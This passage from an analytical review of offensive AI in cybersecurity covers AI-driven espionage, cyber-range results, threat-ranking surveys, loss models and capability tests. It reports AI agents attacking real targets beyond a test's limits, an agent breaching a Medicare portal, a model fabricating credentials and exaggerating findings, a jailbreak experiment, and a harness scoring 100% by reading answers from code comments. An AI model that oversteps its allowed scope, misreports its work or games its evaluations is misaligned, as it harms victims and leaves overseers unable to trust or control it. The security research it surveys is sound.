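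A real case followed within months. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for espionage against about 30 organizations. They included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September. It estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, including reconnaissance, lateral movement and sorting stolen data, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. The attackers succeeded against a few targets. Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or made up login details, so the operators had to check its results.

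People chose the targets and approved the important steps, so this was not quite what Mirsky and colleagues had thought unlikely. But AI was working its way through the networks of very different organizations, which was the core of what they had thought unlikely. The campaign also does not fit well with the idea that many fast attacks would replace covert ones, because the group pursued about 30 targets at machine speed while still trying to spy on them unnoticed.

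### Attacks on test networks in 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test AI models. One of the easier ranges, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company with weak defences. In April 2026, the institute announced that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that the exercise has 32 steps and takes human professionals about 20 hours, and that the model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

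The institute then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that these two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for each model:

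| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The five hours in the headline refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Besides applying known techniques, the models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

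Several test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that limit help with hacking in the public versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the range had automated security controls but no staff to detect and respond to intruders. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, although they had no login credentials. They therefore started much like an attacker who already had a foothold, so the test is better evidence of their ability to move through a network than of their ability to get into one.

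The effect of other conditions is harder to judge. The range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to navigate but also fewer ways in. The institute considers the results a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

Results from the security firm Irregular were more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had an average success rate of 59% in scenarios that require a complete attack, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that involve finding new flaws in real software and hardware, it solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones. A model that succeeds in every run on one network may therefore still fail on others.

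The original forecast was about incidents, so a result on a cyber range does not count towards it. The strongest evidence from incidents is still a campaign in which people made the main decisions. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from September, refers to recent cases in which AI systems attacked real targets outside the limits of a security test, although they had been told only to complete the test. The authors did not consider this kind of incident. Every forecast in the survey assumes a human adversary with a goal, and no criminal or hostile state directed these attacks.

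### Why the autonomy forecast aged as it did

Mirsky and colleagues were sceptical because AI could not "effectively learn new tasks on its own". An attacker would therefore have to collect data, train a model for the task and test it without knowing much about the victim's network. Running a large model inside the network also risked detection. They concluded that attackers would be restricted to tasks they could prepare elsewhere, which was sound reasoning for the machine learning of 2021.

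General-purpose models removed most of the need for training because their developers have already paid for it, and the models can take on an unfamiliar task using instructions and the results of their previous steps. Happe and Cito found that off-the-shelf models contained enough knowledge for penetration testing without further training on security. One prototype cost between $0.10 and $11.64 to run, depending on the model, although they warn that the newest models can cost thousands of dollars for a few hours' work. The survey's achievability ratings are also out of date because they included the effort of building and training a tool.

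Remote access removed much of the second obstacle, because the model can stay on its provider's computers while only commands and their results pass to and from the victim's network. Mirsky and colleagues had listed sending observations out of the network and running the model elsewhere as a way to avoid detection. In 2021 that model would have been a narrow one with a single job, and they do not seem to have considered what would follow if a remote model could plan the whole operation.

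Company networks were also more predictable than the authors supposed. Happe and Cito cite industry studies finding that more than 90% of Global Fortune 1000 companies use Active Directory as their main system for controlling access. Professional testers repeatedly find the same mistakes, and many have published descriptions of them, which are probably in the models' training data. An attacker's model may therefore recognize most of what it finds in an unfamiliar network.

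Some of the constraint remains. The attacker still needs a connection to the compromised machines, and defenders can detect that traffic over time. Unreliable models increase the risk of detection, since each retry gives defenders another chance to notice. Zero Energy could not measure this risk because nobody was watching the network. For the same reason, the result does not refute the panel's view that defenders have an edge in detecting execution, persistence and privilege escalation. But it weakens the authors' explanation for that edge, because an attacker no longer has to train a model on site.

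Relying on a remote model also gives its provider a chance to intervene. Anthropic could detect the espionage campaign because it was running on Anthropic's service. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that, in tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for prohibited cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. An attacker can escape this supervision by downloading a model and running it on rented or stolen computers, without having to train a new model or bring one into the victim's network.

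## How later research on AI misuse ranks and measures the same threats

Since 2023, some researchers have asked far more people questions like those in the survey by Mirsky and colleagues. Others have tried to replace ratings with facts an analyst can check, or with estimates of money lost.

### Direct successors

Schröer, Apruzzese and colleagues (2024), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), draw on the widest range of sources. They analysed 95 research papers, 38 briefings from security conferences such as Black Hat, a user study with 549 respondents and the opinions of 12 experts, and applied the same criteria about the technology to all of them. They consider risks to people as well as to systems, and write that no earlier work had given a holistic picture of how AI can help attackers.

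This is a fair comment on Mirsky and colleagues' survey, which covered only organizations and questioned only specialists. But the user study's 549 respondents had very mixed expertise, and its sources include laypeople, who can report a fear of cloned voices but have little basis for judging how easily a company could detect malware. The study is therefore better evidence of what people worry about than of which threats are worst.

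Mehra, Aßmuth and Prieß (2025), in *Graph of Effort*, report that Schröer and colleagues could fit most uses of AI described in technical papers and briefings into the steps of ATT&CK. Non-technical papers mostly used other headings, such as warfare, attacks on society and privacy. Mirsky and colleagues' framework thus suits the technical literature but covers less of the wider debate. Happe and Cito note that Mirsky and colleagues' top result matches a separate user study of professional penetration testers, which highlighted machine learning's potential for phishing.

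Mehra and colleagues knew of no attempt to quantify the threat of offensive AI except the one by Mirsky and co-authors. They wanted a score that a company's own analysts could work out for a single software flaw. It measures the effort an attacker would need to use AI in each of four steps: reconnaissance, weaponization (preparing the malicious file or input), delivery and exploitation. For each step, the analyst answers up to three yes-or-no questions:

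1. Does a ready-to-use AI tool or model exist? If so, the step scores 0.
2. If not, does a dataset or training setup exist? If so, it scores 1.
3. If not, could the attacker generate training data automatically? It scores 2 for yes and 3 for no.

The flaw's overall score is the lowest of the four, so a low number is bad news for the defender. Analysts can skip steps that do not apply. Mehra and colleagues worked through two real flaws:

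| Step | Login page of Vivaz, a service-desk program | Juniper network switch |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 2 | 3 |
| Weaponization | 0 | Skipped |
| Delivery | 0 | Skipped |
| Exploitation | Skipped | Skipped |
| Overall | 0 | 3 |

The Vivaz flaw lets an attacker insert database commands through the login page. Mehra and colleagues knew of no tool for finding websites that run the affected program, but a web crawler could collect the data to train one. A large language model can already write the malicious request and help send it. The Juniper flaw requires local access to a switch. An attacker would need inside information to learn which companies own one, so the researchers saw no sensible way to train a model to find them.

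Choosing the lowest score is questionable because the attacker has to complete every necessary step, so the hardest one limits the attack. By that rule, the Vivaz flaw would score 2. A score of 0 also does not show that AI adds anything. Mehra and colleagues admit that ordinary software could write the Vivaz request just as well. Mirsky and colleagues' profit rating, by contrast, was specifically about the gain from using AI.

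Because language models can write most kinds of code and text, many flaws will probably score 0. Mehra and colleagues expect ties and suggest combining their score with CVSS, a standard severity score from 0 to 10. The method's advantage is that two analysts who disagree can look for the tool or dataset in question. Mehra and colleagues leave it to future field research to determine whether attackers actually use AI more often against low-scoring flaws.

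### A panel of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a much larger survey, covering 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey included 272 experts from 37 countries, each with at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. Of these, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

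The organizers recruited participants through direct invitations, colleagues' nominations, professional networks and a public form for self-nominations. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through nominations, 163 took part.

The experts rated severity only for risks they knew about. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the following five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as before, and once assuming practical, cost-effective countermeasures.

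"Weapons & cyberattacks" had a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5 without new countermeasures, the same as dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers. On average, the experts estimated a 21% probability of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks, or 12% with countermeasures. When all participants chose their three most concerning risks, 26.8% included this one, more than chose any other.

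The category combines malware with biological, nuclear and autonomous weapons, so its score reflects fear of engineered pandemics as well as ransomware. The study does not rank cyberattacks separately. A cloned-voice call to an accounts department belongs under "fraud & scams", which was not among the five most severe risks. This does not contradict the 2021 and 2023 panels, which ranked impersonation first among threats to an organization. On the Delphi study's financial scale, a loss of $25.6 million, like Arup's, is "substantial", the middle level.

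The experts' opinions converged more on some questions than on others. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers lay within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. They applied this test to ratings of who is vulnerable and who is responsible. The experts agreed mostly about extreme cases: 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings reached consensus, but only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones did. Saeri and colleagues set no such threshold for severity. The typical severity estimate was near the middle of the scale, but the experts differed sharply over how likely a catastrophe was.

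This design fixes several faults of the earlier panels. Written descriptions of each level make it more likely that two panelists mean the same thing by "severe", and repeated rounds let them correct misunderstandings. The data are public, so other researchers can see how far apart the answers were, which they can't tell from Mirsky and colleagues' averages.

The survey's size makes it less reliable than it may seem, because only 84 of the participants listed weapons and cyberattacks as areas of expertise, and more answers do not remove a bias that most respondents share. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. The 21% is an average of beliefs, and there is no record of past catastrophes to check it against. The five leading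 risks were only 0.05 points apart, so their order means little.

### From attack steps to expected losses

A threat score has no unit, so a company cannot compare it with the price of a defence. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate losses in dollars instead. The lead author works at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk. They modelled nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states, and combined four quantities in each:

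expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

The model multiplies the probabilities of success at each ATT&CK step an attack requires, on the assumption that the attacker must succeed at every one. Suppose 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, an attack has five steps with a 50% chance of success each, and a successful attack costs the victim $200,000. About 3.1% of attempts succeed, and the expected annual loss is $6.25 million. If AI raises the chance at each step to 60%, about 7.8% of attempts succeed and the loss grows to about $15.6 million, almost 2.5 times as much.

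Murray and colleagues drew their baseline from records and case studies from a time when AI gave attackers little or no help, and had an expert review each risk model. To estimate how much AI improves attackers' abilities, they used two tests of hacking skill. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities that an AI system must detect, exploit or patch. The estimators judged how each quantity in the risk model would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks of a given difficulty. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) had used the same approach on a simpler attack, modeled with three probabilities.

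Nine cybersecurity experts made these estimates for one scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Language models simulating experts produced the estimates for the other scenarios, and a human expert checked those estimates for implausible values. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges to produce a distribution of possible losses, which shows how uncertain the result is.

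In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of 2025 raised the expected loss above the baseline. A system that could reliably solve every task in the two tests raised it much further. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. It affected both the number of attacks and their quality, and its estimated benefit to attackers was greatest in execution, impact and initial access.

The 2021 and 2023 panels had also chosen initial access, but alongside reconnaissance and resource development, and they expected AI to help defenders more in execution. Part of this difference arises because Murray and colleagues sometimes set the success of reconnaissance and resource development at 100% in their model and counted failures there as fewer attempts. In those cases, AI could not raise the probability of success in these steps, so the result is weak evidence against the panels.

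The new method still relies on opinion, but it makes disagreements easier to locate. Someone who doubts the total can identify which probability they think is wrong and recalculate. The most doubtful inputs were the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per attack, which the human experts disagreed about much more than they did about probabilities. The language models gave lower estimates than the human experts, with greater stated confidence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) found that the models' estimates barely changed when researchers switched between the two hacking tests, but those estimates could still all be too high or too low.

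A larger gap concerns deception, the main worry of both earlier panels. Murray and colleagues had no suitable test of social engineering, so even in the phishing scenario they inferred the benefit of AI from hacking tasks. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still describes the field's methodological foundation as a small number of publications.

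### What capability tests measure

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that common tests overstate harm and credit a model with work done by the software around it. This software, which they call the harness, includes the model's tools, its memory and the instructions that coordinate several copies of the model. If the tests are misleading, loss estimates based on them are misleading too.

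To test the claim about harm, they used five copies of a small language model to try to get two larger ones to give dangerous help, such as instructions for making explosives or a phishing email. They made 225 attempts against each larger model. Another AI model, used as a judge, marked 60.9% of the attempts against GPT-4o and 40% of those against Claude Sonnet 4 as successful. One of the researchers then read the answers marked successful and found usable harmful content in 45.8% of all attempts against GPT-4o and in none against Claude. The judge had often marked well-organized refusals as compliance.

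The figure of zero depends on one person's reading, and that person did not record the individual decisions. Three automated graders, using a published scheme that also counts partial compliance, found harmful answers from Claude in about 2% to 12% of the attempts they scored. They agreed that GPT-4o was much worse, so the main finding holds. But the experiment tested whether a model will help an attacker, and gives little evidence of how capable the model would be if it did.

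In the other experiment, which tested capability, Riegler and colleagues planted nine flaws in a program of about 550 lines and had a small model look for them. With a harness that included fixed search patterns and hand-written test inputs, the system found all nine. Without those aids, the model identified two of the faulty lines and could not use any of the flaws to crash the program. An early version of the harness scored 100% because it read the answers from comments in the code.

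This example clearly shows how a combined score can mislead, but it is extreme because the researchers had improved the harness over five versions against the same nine flaws, and the model was tiny by current standards. They cite broader evidence from another team, which found that the same model's success rate on 89 computer tasks ranged from 20% to 80%, depending on the harness.

The best argument for testing models comes from the same observation. Developers test a model with their own harness, and an attacker may build a better one, so the result is a lower bound on the danger. It is also the only evidence available before release, and developers who publish a model's weights cannot take them back. Riegler and colleagues accept this and regard restrictions on models as necessary but insufficient.

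Tests can also avoid these faults. In the AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, testers can see whether a model breaks into a simulated network, so they don't have to infer success from the tone of an answer. If testers change only the model and keep the harness the same, the difference in results is due to the model. Tests can also measure what AI adds. Anthropic's proposed severity scale for jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, gives a score of zero if a public tool would achieve the same result in a reasonable time.

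### Harm without a malicious operator

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of this until September, according to Information Age's "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Mirsky and colleagues' definition of offensive AI requires a malicious task, so it excludes this breach but would cover a company employee who used the same agent to steal records.

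Most of the later work, like the survey, limits its scope to deliberate attacks. *Exploiting AI for Attacks* (Schröer, Pajola and colleagues, 2025) defines offensive AI by a deliberate violation of security or privacy. Mehra and colleagues assume an adversary, and each of Murray and colleagues' scenarios begins with a human attacker.

The Delphi study's classification is wider. Its "weapons & cyberattacks" category also requires a person using AI as a weapon. But its "dangerous capabilities" category covers harm from misuse, from an AI system whose goals conflict with people's, or from an accident, and explicitly includes hacking. The Medicare breach fits this second category. It might also fit a separate category for AI that pursues its own goals, depending on why the agent acted as it did. The experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, almost the same as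 for weapons and cyberattacks.

The distinction may matter little at first to the owner of a breached system, since stolen credentials and open ports look the same whoever exploits them. It matters more for measurement, because half of the motivation term in Mirsky and colleagues' threat score is the attacker's profit, which has no meaning when nobody intended an attack. Murray and colleagues' formula would be easier to adapt, by replacing attackers and attempts with the number of agents at work and how often they exceed their instructions.
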